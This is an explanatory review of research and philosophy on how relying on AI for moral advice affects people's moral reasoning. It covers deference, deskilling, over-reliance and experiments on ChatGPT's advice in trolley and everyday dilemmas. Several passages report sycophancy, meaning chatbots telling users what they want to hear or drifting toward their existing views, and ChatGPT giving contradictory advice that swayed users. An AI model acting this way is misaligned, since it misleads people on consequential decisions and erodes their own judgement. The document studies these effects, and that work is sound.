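# How Delegating Moral Judgement to AI Affects Human Moral Reasoning

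## What is delegated, and what could change

Delegating moral judgement to AI means letting a computer system supply part of the answer to a question about what is right. People do this when they ask a chatbot whether to forgive a friend, for example. Employers do it when they use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to reject a job applicant, and judges do it when they consult a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have asked whether delegating makes people reach different verdicts, weigh values differently, lose the ability to judge for themselves, or change their moral ideas.

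A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, person or policy is right, wrong, permitted or required. Moral reasoning is the process that leads to it: finding considerations, weighing them and applying them to the case. A moral concept is a notion such as fairness, consent or responsibility, and it determines what a person counts as morally relevant. For example, a daughter is deciding whether to move her 84-year-old father into a care home. He has fallen twice this winter, but he wants to stay in his own house, and she once promised him he could. "He should move" is a moral judgement. Weighing his safety against his wishes and her promise is moral reasoning. Whether she counts his muttered "do what you like" as consent depends on her concept of consent.

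### Asking, deferring, delegating

The daughter could describe the situation to a chatbot and treat the reply like a letter from a sensible aunt. She had overlooked one fact in the reply, that her father's one close friend lives across the road. She thinks it over and decides. This is moral advice, meaning a recommendation on a moral question that leaves the decision with the person who asked.

Or she could take the chatbot's word that he should move, without seeing why. This is moral deference. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012), a philosophy paper about an imaginary app that answers ethical queries, identifies deference by what sustains the belief. If the chatbot's reply prompts the daughter's belief but she comes to hold it for reasons she can see, she has not deferred. A transcript of the chat therefore cannot show whether she deferred, because two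 people can read the same reply and only one of them take it on trust.

Howell also separates deferring in action from deferring in belief. The daughter might sign the papers as the chatbot recommends without forming a view about whether that is right. Howell distinguishes three kinds of deference in belief and finds each more troubling than the one before. In empirical deference, she relies on the chatbot for a fact, such as how often men with her father's history break a hip. In derivative deference, she relies on it to apply values she already holds, as a believer asks a priest how to square honesty with honouring one's parents. In foundational deference, she adopts a value from it that she did not have before, such as the view that grown children owe their parents nothing they did not agree to. Philosophers dispute whether moral deference is objectionable at all.

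Delegation means letting an AI system decide or act on one's behalf, and it requires no belief from the person who delegates. The daughter lets an agent compare homes, accept a place and write to her father with the news. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of conversations with the chatbot Claude, gives the hypothetical example of someone who knows what a local forest is worth and wants it protected, but is short of time and has an AI draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates that person's position, the error is in the act, and their beliefs and values are unaffected.

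People say they are more willing to consult an AI than to let it draft messages or act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people in the US and UK how three AI advisers handled everyday dilemmas, then asked which of them, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser, 27% about letting one draft a message for review, and 38% about letting one act for them. Consulting and acting can be compared more directly because both covered the same six tasks, while drafting involved other situations. The tasks were hypothetical, so the figures show what people think they would allow.

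### Four things that could change

Suppose the daughter meant to keep her father at home, talked to a chatbot, and then decided that he should move. She might have changed her mind without the chatbot, because moral judgements shift on their own. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, with no AI involved. Between the two sessions, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. To show that a chatbot changed people's judgements, researchers therefore need to compare people randomly assigned to get advice or no advice, or to get advice for or against an option.

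An experiment can show that advice changed people's answers but reveal little about why. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, either with or without an argument. Both kinds of advice influenced their judgements. Advice without an argument gives people no reasons to weigh, so it is hard to interpret the change it produced as a change in their values.

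A changed weighting of values means that one consideration now counts for more against another, such as the father's safety against his independence. The daughter's weights can change without affecting her verdict. For example, she would have moved him into the home anyway, but now does it for his sake and no longer for the sake of her job. She can also reach a different verdict with the same weights, if all she learned was that the home has a nurse on duty at night. Distinguishing these cases takes a series of decisions in which the same two values conflict and the stakes vary, such as whether he should give up driving or cook alone. If she consistently sides with safety at lower levels of danger than before, her weights have changed.

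Park and colleagues wrote advice that varied in both its verdict and its reasons. In one dilemma, the choice was between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who ranked caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because going shows care. A second also recommended the party, but because going shows competence and builds a reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend includes not overextending oneself. A study that recorded only verdicts would have missed the difference between the first two advisers. Across eight dilemmas, participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite decision (40% of choices), compared with 31% for the one that matched both their values and their decision and 29% for the one that matched only their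 decision.

Moral deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to notice, weigh and act on moral considerations. For the weighing part, Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, supplies something close to a test specification. Hills holds that understanding why a moral claim is true consists in a set of abilities. Say the claim is that the father should not be made to move, and the reason is that he has not agreed to it. The daughter understands this if she can:

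1. follow someone else's explanation of it;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. reach the verdict when she has only the reason;
4. reach the right verdict in a similar case from a similar reason (an aunt, say, who agreed only under pressure);
5. give the reason when she has only the verdict;
6. give the right reason in the similar case.

A researcher could test these abilities without the AI, before and after months of using it, and compare the results with those of people who had not used it. The test would need an extra part for noticing, such as a story in which nobody points out the moral problem, and another for acting.

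A changed verdict is not evidence of lost skill, because someone can follow a chatbot once without losing any. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between relying too much on a given occasion and a lasting habit of substituting the machine's processes for one's own judgement, and notes that each can arise without the other. Skill can also decay while verdicts stay the same. If the chatbot always recommends what the daughter would have chosen anyway, her decisions will not show that she has lost the ability to make them herself. Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They count deskilling as a harm to someone's power over their own life only when the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately,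 sensing what matters or acting on it, as moral skill seems likely to be.

A moral concept can change while skill and weights stay the same. Suppose the daughter used to count only a clear yes as consent, but after some weeks of discussion with a chatbot she also counts her father's failure to object. She cares about consent as much as before, but she now moves him without misgivings. An observer would think she had come to care less. A sorting task would distinguish a change in her concept from a change in how much she cares. She would be given a range of cases and asked which involve consent, leaving aside what anyone should do.

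An example Hills takes from the philosopher Karen Jones shows why the cases have to be new. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and can spot flagrant instances, but he is bad at recognizing subtler ones. Jones thinks he should trust the women who can recognize them. If he does, he will correctly label every man they have pointed out to him, but he may still be unable to tell whether the next man he meets is sexist.

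### Two distinctions that cut across each other

Many experiments in moral psychology sort verdicts into deontological and utilitarian. The two conflict in the footbridge dilemma, where a runaway trolley is heading for five people and you can save them only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge onto the track, which will kill him. Utilitarian judgement weighs the total good and harm an act produces, so it favours pushing him, because one death is less bad than five. Deontological judgement follows duties, rights and prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would do more good, and it rules out pushing him because killing an innocent person is prohibited. All six dilemmas in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study involve the same choice between one life and five. Because the ratings changed so much, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong warn against using one or two of them to infer that a person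 has a lasting utilitarian or deontological character.

The other distinction goes back to the sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Action is value-rational (*wertrational*) when it rests on a conscious belief in the worth of some way of behaving "entirely for its own sake and independently of any prospects of external success". It is instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when the person weighs the end, the means and the side effects. The person may also compare one end with another. Jon Elster, writing in Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), interprets instrumental rationality more narrowly as choosing the appropriate means to a given end. The narrower sense suits questions about AI better because it covers only the work that remains once somebody has fixed the goal. In this sense, instrumental reasoning means looking for the most effective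 way to reach a given end, while value-based reasoning means considering which ends and commitments are worth holding.

It is tempting to equate utilitarian with instrumental and deontological with value-based. The daughter's own questions show why that fails:

| | Value-based reasoning | Instrumental reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Is a longer, safer life better for him than a shorter one among his own things? | If his welfare is the goal, which home has the fewest falls? |
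| Deontological | Does a promise she made when he was well still bind her? | If she must keep it, would a stairlift or a night carer help more? |

The claim that AI spreads instrumental reasoning differs from the claim that it makes people more utilitarian, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Some conduct involves neither kind of reasoning. A council clerk who refuses the father a care subsidy because he scores one point under the threshold is following a rule, and may never have asked what the rule is for or whether it is a good one. Elster points out that applying general rules to cases, as law and bureaucracy mostly do, is not means-ends reasoning. Weber put conduct that is close to an automatic reaction to habit in a separate category, traditional action. A person can also refuse to break a promise out of habit, and their answer on a questionnaire would look deontological.

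### Over-reliance without an answer key

Over-reliance means giving an AI's output more weight than its reliability, or the nature of the question, justifies. It is easy to measure in arithmetic. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out how to count them. A person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and answers again. Suppose she correctly multiplies 17 by 24 to get 408, and the AI's answer is 418. Switching to 418 counts as over-reliance, and keeping 408 counts as correct self-reliance. If she had started with 418 and the AI's answer had been 408, switching would count as correct reliance on the AI, and keeping 418 as incorrect self-reliance. Repeating this with many problems gives a rate for each outcome.

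Each of those four counts depends on someone knowing the right answer, and there is no agreed answer in the care home case. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that ethical judgements and life choices lack clear benchmarks, which makes over-reliance harder to detect and potentially more consequential. Their definition also covers delegating when one should not, but this does not help much, because deciding when not to delegate a moral decision is itself a moral judgement.

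Some errors can still be counted, for example when the chatbot misstates the father's legal rights and the daughter believes it. Almost everyone also agrees on the answers to some moral questions, such as Howell's example of whether one may torture people for fun. But hardly anyone needs advice on those questions, and Howell thinks deferring on them would be, if anything, worse than deferring on a controversial matter. A test built from them would be little help in understanding the questions people actually take to a chatbot.

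Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can also make the effect on users' reasoning harder to measure. If the daughter already leans towards the care home and the chatbot warmly agrees, she doesn't change her view, so none of the four counts includes her case. The reply may still have led her to stop thinking there.

When there is no agreed right answer to check a decision against, one common way to assess it is to ask whether the daughter weighed the reasons. A researcher can check whether she asked follow-up questions, whether she looked anything up, and whether she can make the case for keeping her father at home. The last check is less reliable than it seems. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on a clipboard, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements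 with a glued paper slip. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. If people can give good reasons for a verdict they never gave, they can surely do the same for one that came from a chatbot. Records of what the daughter did before deciding are therefore better evidence of how she reasoned than her later account.

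The other way is to check consistency, meaning whether she still endorses the verdict later. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend checking again after days or weeks when the consequences of advice take time to unfold. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such regret is a fairly good sign that the message did not express the sender's values, although people also regret messages that get angry replies. Lack of regret is weaker evidence that a decision did express someone's values. The people in the park endorsed views they had rejected minutes earlier, and a daughter whose values shifted during the conversations will judge her decision by the new values.

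If a daughter consults a chatbot about moving her father into a care home and later changes her mind, that does not prove she relied on it too much. Even when no AI is involved, about one in seven moral ratings switches sides within a week. Researchers would need to compare the share of chatbot users who later reverse their decisions with the share among people who decided unaided. Even that comparison is hard to interpret for a care home decision, because by the time researchers ask again, the daughter will know how well her father has settled in.

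## Philosophical arguments for and against relying on a moral adviser

Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot whether her father should move into a care home, and it correctly says he should. Some philosophers think she still lacks something if she takes its word for it. Others worry that she will become worse at moral judgement if she does this often. Still others think a good enough adviser would help her live up to values she already holds. Philosophers first made most of these arguments about human advisers or imaginary software, but the arguments contain claims that researchers can now check.

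### Taking someone's word for it

The best-known argument against moral deference comes from Hills. Its premise is that testimony can give a person a true moral belief, and perhaps knowledge, but not an understanding of why the belief is true. If the chatbot tells the daughter that it would be wrong to make her father move, and she trusts it, she may now know that it would be wrong. But she still lacks the abilities that Hills requires for understanding, such as being able to explain why.

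This claim is fairly safe when the chatbot gives only a verdict, but less so when the daughter can ask why, object to the answer and ask again. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate and the listener does not mainly defer. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. If that is correct, a daughter who once nursed her dying mother may understand her father's fear of the home better than she could from any explanation, including a chatbot's good reasons.

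Hills also claims that understanding is worth having for the sake of one's character. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her view that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and does not merely have access to one. A Kantian could similarly object that if the daughter keeps her father at home only because a chatbot told her to, she does what duty requires but not because it is her duty. That seems too harsh. If she consulted the chatbot because she badly wanted to do right by her father, she was acting out of concern for what is right, even if she can't say what makes it right. And if trusting a reliable adviser makes a mistake less likely, the harm to her character seems small compared with the harm to her father of losing his home for no good reason.

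The argument is weakest in its last step, which goes from the value of understanding to the advice that people should set moral testimony aside and work things out themselves. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short reply to Hills, accepts that testimony gives people at best knowledge, not understanding. But it denies that this makes relying on testimony bad, or that people would understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony. People can use a verdict as a starting point for their own thinking. Once someone has told the daughter that it would be wrong to make her father move, she can look for the reason and may find it.

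Someone who has good reason to distrust their own judgement on a question, and who knows a better judge, should probably defer on that question for now. Peter, the man in Karen Jones's example who cannot spot subtle sexism, would go on wronging women while he practised judging for himself. The daughter is in a similar position if she suspects that she favours the move because it would make her own working life easier. Hills could accept this and still hold that it would be better for Peter to learn to recognise the sexism himself.

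An AI adviser makes it harder to know when deferring is safe. Peter can choose women whose judgement has proved right when he looked more closely at a case. The daughter may know that the chatbot is usually right about medication, but that is weak evidence that it is right about promises to parents. The chatbot also has only her side of the story. If she describes the falls in detail and leaves out the friend across the road, its reply will reflect her bias, and a sycophantic reply will strengthen it. An aunt who has met the father could object to the daughter's account.

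On the other hand, a chatbot will explain itself at any hour and as often as the daughter likes, unlike most aunts. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, see a drawback in this convenience. A good human mentor steps back as the learner improves, but software built to give moral advice would keep giving it. Peter has to judge for himself whenever his friends are out of the room, while the daughter can always consult the chatbot on her phone.

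### Can a machine give moral advice at all?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to machine advisers in particular. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will most likely live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam loves his father and can't decide. He installs an app that reproduces the advice a panel of ethics experts would give, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night.

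Sparrow compares Adam, who uses an app to resolve a moral dilemma, with Brian, who uses one to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a garage diagnose his car. Brian and Charles seem sensible, while Adam seems shallow. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain that a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, and if the garage gets the diagnosis wrong, Charles can tell himself that he was not at fault. But if Adam comes to think that he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for his own decision, and having used the best app available will not help him.

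This shows that Adam cannot hand over responsibility, but not that he cannot get good advice from an app. He would look just as shallow if he obeyed a wise uncle as thoughtlessly, and much less shallow if he spent the evening arguing with the app before making up his mind. The example is therefore mainly evidence against thoughtless deference to any adviser, human or AI.

Sparrow also makes an objection specific to machines, that moral advice gets its weight partly from the life of the person who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice can show what is at stake in it. The same sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and no face or body through which people could tell a wise machine from a foolish one. Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, and can offer ethical advice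 only in the way a book can.

Sparrow accepts that facts help with moral decisions, and that theoretical advice whose value does not depend on its source, such as an explanation of expected utility, can too. A lot of useful moral advice seems to be of this sort, so the restriction may be small. For example, the father's friendship with the man across the road matters just as much whoever points it out. The comparison with a book also fits an app that returns a verdict better than it fits the chatbots that became popular after Sparrow wrote. Unlike a book, a chatbot can ask what her father said last week and take her answer into account.

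Sparrow could reply that a woman who has moved her own father into a home can tell the daughter what the months afterwards were like for her, while a chatbot can only pass on what other people have said about their own experiences. That seems right, but it means only that a machine cannot speak from experience and that people shouldn't treat its words as if it could. This is much weaker than the claim that machines cannot give moral advice.

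### Practice, and what happens without it

Hills and Sparrow focus mostly on single decisions, while the philosopher Shannon Vallor considers the cumulative effect of many decisions on people. She made her argument about soldiers and automated weapons in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and extended it in 2015 to other technologies, including social robots.

Vallor uses honesty as an example of how people develop moral skill. They practise telling the truth, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest, and with enough repetition learn to see for themselves whom to tell, when, how and how much. This skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, because a person can have it and not use it reliably. If machines take over the situations in which people would have practised, people may lose the skill or never develop it. Vallor compares this to how automated factory tools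 devalued machinists' skills. Vallor thinks the risk remains even when a human supervises an autonomous weapon and can step in, presumably because watching a decision gives less practice than making one.

*Rituals and Machines* (2019), an article about the 2015 version, quotes its central premise: moral skills are "typically acquired in specific practices" that offer the right conditions and enough repetition. The article adds that learners also need appropriate feedback. Vallor says that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question and depends on how they use it. For AI advice, the argument comes down to four claims, any of which could be false:

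1. *People improve at moral judgement through practice with feedback, and get worse without it.* The difficulty is that moral decisions often come with poor feedback. The daughter will never find out how her father would have done at home, so making such decisions may not have taught people much even before AI. A researcher could test new members of a hospital ethics committee before and after a year of cases, and compare them with colleagues who did not serve.
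2. *AI replaces thinking that people would otherwise have done.* Often there may have been little thinking to replace. Someone who would have followed a first impulse, or copied a friend, loses no practice by asking a chatbot. To check this, researchers could randomly assign some regular users to go without a chatbot for a month and have everyone record how they reached their decisions.
3. *People do not get the practice elsewhere.* They might, either in time that the AI has freed or in the conversation itself, if they argue with it. The same records would show whether users do less moral thinking in total or only do it in different places.
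4. *The loss shows when people have to judge alone, and it lasts.* A skill can get rusty and come back within days, like a language learned at school. Researchers would need to test people as soon as they lose access to the AI and again some weeks later.

The argument fails if any one of these claims is false. Evidence that people rely heavily on chatbots is relevant to the second claim at most, so it does not establish the argument. Studies of other skills are relevant to the first and fourth, but they can't show that moral judgement works like those skills.

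Vallor does not think technology always has this effect. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying, and let them take on more demanding work. Care robots could have either effect, according to the 2015 argument as *Rituals and Machines* reports it. Nurses learn to talk to, touch and empathise with patients through practice. A robot that replaced the nurse would take that experience away, while one that took over only the tasks that overburden nurses could leave them more time for it. *Carebots and Caregivers*, an earlier paper by Vallor, argues that caring for someone may have moral value for the carer too, and that any assessment of such robots should consider this.

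Likewise, an AI agent that compares fees and fills in forms gives the daughter a free evening to spend with her father, but one that writes to tell him he is moving spares her from telling him face to face. Both save her time, so a study that measured only how much she delegated would miss the difference.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disagrees with Vallor about the source of deskilling, arguing that it is most likely to come from technology changing what institutions can do, and less likely to come from individuals failing to develop the right traits. For example, a hospital might close its ethics committee because staff now ask a chatbot. Each doctor might score as well as ever on a test of moral judgement, so testing individuals would not detect that the hospital had lost the meeting at which someone could say no. *Rituals and Machines* makes a related objection to the remedy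 of telling people to choose their technology carefully. It argues that this puts too much blame on individuals, who don't choose as freely or as rationally as the advice assumes.

### An adviser that applies the user's own values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue in favour of AI advisers on the grounds that people often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack information or time, or because they are biased. For example, a shopper who cares about animals might buy eggs because of the picture on the box, and racist intuitions might distort the judgements of someone committed to equality. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not.

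The proposed remedy is software that takes the user's principles, gathers the relevant facts and finds the option that best fits those principles. Giubilini and Savulescu model it on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, their adviser leaves the choice of values to the user. Its advice has the form "if *these* are your principles then you ought to do *x*". A panel of moral experts would set some limits, such as ruling out advice to kill or steal. Users who could not state their principles could answer questions about cases or choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts.

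The argument depends on four assumptions, and Liu and colleagues attack all of them from the side of moral psychology.

One assumption is that inconsistency is a failing. Liu and colleagues reply that people weigh values differently in different situations partly because they need to adapt, so some inconsistency is useful. This objection does not apply to the shopper, who wanted free-range eggs and got something else. It is stronger in the daughter's case. She might put safety first when deciding whether her father should drive and independence first when deciding whether he should cook, and neither decision need be a mistake.

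Another assumption is that users can tell the software what they value. According to Liu and colleagues, people are never free of framing and bias, so they can never enter their "true" values. People partly construct their values as they face particular choices, and events can change those values quickly, as watching the video of George Floyd's murder did for some. If the daughter sets up the adviser on the evening of her father's second fall, she will rank safety very high. A week later, when she finds him laughing with his friend, she might rank it lower, but the software would keep applying the values she entered that evening.

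Giubilini and Savulescu largely concede this point in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), written with Porsdam Mann and other colleagues. Citing Liu and colleagues, they agree that earlier proposals, including their own from 2017, treat personal morality as static. They propose iSAGE, a language model trained on a person's own writing and records of their choices, which would follow their values as they shift. In their example, a woman called Alex cares about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. The system tells her that the gaps between visits to her parents are growing, and that over the past year her career has become a higher priority relative to her family. They say that nobody has yet tested language models for this purpose, and warn that such a portrait of users' values could leave them unsure of themselves and lead to a kind of moral deskilling.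 Even an accurate record would show Alex only that her priorities have changed, and she would still have to judge whether the change is for the better.

Giubilini and Savulescu also assume that advice based on the user's own values respects the user's autonomy. Liu and colleagues object on Kantian grounds that this advice would come from an outside expert with an imprecise record of her values at one moment, rather than from the user herself. This objection seems too strong, since it would also count against asking an old friend who knows her well. Their existentialist objection, from Jean-Paul Sartre, works better against the ready-made versions of the adviser. In Sartre's example, a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother can ask a priest, but he knows roughly what that priest will say, so he has already half chosen the answer by choosing the priest. Someone who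 picks the Catholic or the utilitarian adviser has half chosen the answer in the same way.

Lastly, Giubilini and Savulescu assume that surprising advice will make users think, even when they dislike it. In their example, an adviser recommends that someone who wants to be altruistic in the most effective way give half their income to charity. That person might decide to give a third, or conclude that they are not a utilitarian after all. In both cases, their principles and their judgements about particular cases then fit together better, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

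Liu and colleagues, by contrast, expect that people's decisions to accept or reject the advice will be affected by the same biases the adviser was supposed to correct, because those decisions are themselves moral judgements. They cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI's verdict when it agreed with their existing moral and political views. An adviser that people follow only when they agree with it would be reduced to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". If the software also learned from which advice its users accepted, it would gradually start recommending whatever they already thought. Liu and colleagues wrote this before sycophancy in chatbots became a common complaint, and it describes that problem quite well.

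They overreach only in suggesting that anyone able to tell good moral advice from bad would hardly need it. People can often recognise a good reason they would never have come up with, much as they can check a crossword answer they couldn't find. When the chatbot's reply mentioned her father's friend, the daughter saw at once that the friend mattered.

Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about a narrow adviser for doctors, who often have to decide quickly and already share a framework of four principles: respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. But the framework doesn't settle how to weigh the principles when they conflict, and Liu and colleagues expect doctors to be subject to the same biases and risk of deskilling as everyone else.

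### An adviser that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, want AI to improve people's moral thinking but object to the design that Giubilini and Savulescu propose. In that design, once users have entered their values, they only have to accept or reject the result and need not understand how it follows from those values. Lara and Deckers suspect that if the machine stopped working, users' decisions might not be much better than before they used it. They also doubt that users would question their values, especially if they thought the machine was reliable.

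Their alternative starts from the user's own answer. The daughter might say that her father should move because he would be safer. The assistant could then check whether people of his age and condition have fewer falls in care homes. It could ask what she means by "safer", and point out that last month she defended his right to take risks when he wanted to keep driving. It could tell her how ethicists have argued about such cases and where her view differs from common opinion. It might also warn her that she has slept badly and should decide tomorrow. She makes the final decision, and the assistant could then help her carry it out.

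Lara and Deckers mention some simple forerunners, including an interactive program about Dax Cowart, who suffered severe burns in an accident and insisted on his right to stop treatment. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time the program asked them whether to grant his request, then showed them information or a point of view that might change their minds.

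Such an assistant probably cannot be neutral. Lara and Deckers want it to have no bias towards particular values, but *AI Moral Enhancement* observes that its check against ethical debates and common opinion begins to introduce substantive moral content. Giubilini and colleagues add that emphasising logical rigour may favour some theories of what morality is over others and leave too little room for emotion. The choice of questions also matters, even when each question is fair. A daughter asked only "What exactly did you promise him?" may well reach a different decision from one asked only "How would you feel if he fell again?"

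An assistant that asks questions instead of giving answers may also not work in practice. Someone who has to accept or refuse a place by Friday may want an answer, and can easily switch to a chatbot that gives one. Even if she keeps using the assistant, she may learn only to answer its questions, because if it always raises the moral problem, she gets no practice at noticing one herself.

### Where the two sides expect different results

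Data cannot settle all of this. Suppose the daughter made every decision well with an adviser's help and never understood why any of them was right. Hills would say that she was missing something important, and a strict utilitarian would say that she was missing very little. Or suppose people found a chatbot's condolences as moving as a widow's. Sparrow could say that they were making a mistake. But the two sides also disagree about what will happen when people use these systems:

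| What researchers could do | What the critics' arguments predict | What the defenders' arguments predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give people a verdict with reasons, then a new case and no adviser | People remember the verdict but cannot apply the reason | People apply the reason, at least if they could ask questions about it |
| Give people advice that follows from their stated principles but clashes with their opinion | They reject the advice and keep both the principles and the opinion (Liu and colleagues) | They revise one or the other (Giubilini and Savulescu) |
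| Ask people for their values on several different days | The values shift enough to change the advice (Liu and colleagues) | The values are stable enough for the advice to be useful |
| Take the adviser away after months of use | People judge worse than those who never had it (Vallor) | People judge better, if the adviser asked questions and did not only give verdicts (Lara and Deckers) |
| Record what people do with the time they save | They do less moral thinking overall | They spend more of it on the people they care for |

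The critics also predict both that people will come to accept advice with little thought and that they will reject whatever they don't already agree with. These predictions are hard to reconcile. If people mostly reject unwelcome advice, AI advisers will change few moral judgements and mainly make users more confident. The quality of the advice will matter a great deal if people mostly accept it, because advisers will then change many judgements.

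Both could be true of the same person on different questions. The daughter might ignore a chatbot on abortion, where she has held a firm view for years, but follow it on whether a muttered "do what you like" counts as consent, which she had never thought about. If so, advice should have the largest effect on unfamiliar questions and the smallest on those people argue about in public, and an experiment that used only famous controversies would underestimate the effect.

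## Experiments with a single piece of AI advice

In the simplest experiment on AI advice, people read one recommendation, picked at random, and say what they think is right. Their answers depend a good deal on which recommendation they read. They would hardly depend on it if people accepted moral advice only when it suited them, as Liu and colleagues expect. The reasons offered with the recommendation seem to matter much less, which is harder to explain.

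### Trolley dilemmas and the first ChatGPT

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ran their experiment three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They asked the chatbot, in several wordings and always in a new conversation, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them, together with either the footbridge dilemma or the switch dilemma. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. The researchers told some participants that the text came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

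In the footbridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, a later study by the same team, reports that 63% of people who read ChatGPT's case for the sacrifice thought it right to push the man, compared with 25% of those who read its case against. When the same texts were attributed to the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice also shifted judgements in the switch dilemma.

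Krügel and colleagues describe the two advisers' influence as almost the same. That seems to overstate ChatGPT's influence in the footbridge dilemma, where opposite advice from ChatGPT left people's judgements 38 percentage points apart, compared with 55 points for the moral adviser. The difference between the advisers only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The result shows that knowing the source did not protect people from the advice, but it is weaker evidence that the source made no difference.

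Asked afterwards, 80% of participants thought they would have made the same judgement without the advice. This figure does not prove that people underestimate the influence, because a 38-point gap between the readers of two texts could arise if each text moved an average of only 19% of its readers, and 20% of participants admitted that they would have judged differently. Better evidence comes from what participants thought their judgement would have been without advice. They were assigned a text at random, so the groups should have started with similar views and would have given similar answers if they could discount the effect of the advice. Instead, their answers leaned towards the side their text argued for, in both dilemmas and with both advisers. This suggests that people had adopted the view in the advice and believed they would have held it anyway, even though ChatGPT might just as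 easily have argued against it.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents but analysed only the 767 (41%) who could later identify both their adviser and the advice. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense in a study of how people respond to advice they have taken in. The effect on everyone who was shown the advice was probably smaller than the reported effect.

Krügel and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgement goes beyond their data. ChatGPT's contradictory advice certainly makes it unreliable, but people disagree about the footbridge dilemma, and the experiment could not measure whether participants' judgements got worse.

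The follow-up study, in which 1,269 people faced the footbridge dilemma, suggests that the effect does not depend on ChatGPT's arguments. When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70% favoured pushing after advice to push and 27% after advice not to. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, so the gap was if anything wider. Adding arguments did not make the moral adviser more persuasive either. The version published in 2026, *Justification optional*, suggests that advice may offer people an easy way to escape from a dilemma. This is plausible for the footbridge, where both options are horrible and some people may be glad of any reason to stop thinking about them. It is less plausible for questions that few people would need to escape, such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle.

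### Advice about everyday conflicts

That question comes from *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), which reports three experiments on everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others. In the laptop dilemma, you have agreed to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The egoistic advice was about what an extra $100 could pay for and included a prediction that the uncle would understand. The altruistic advice was about trust and keeping one's word.

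In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with a piece of advice. For some people the advice was always egoistic and for others always altruistic. Landes and colleagues attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People answered on a slider from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic one). Those who got egoistic advice answered about 13 points lower than those who got altruistic advice. The name on the advice made no detectable difference to their answers, but they rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy.

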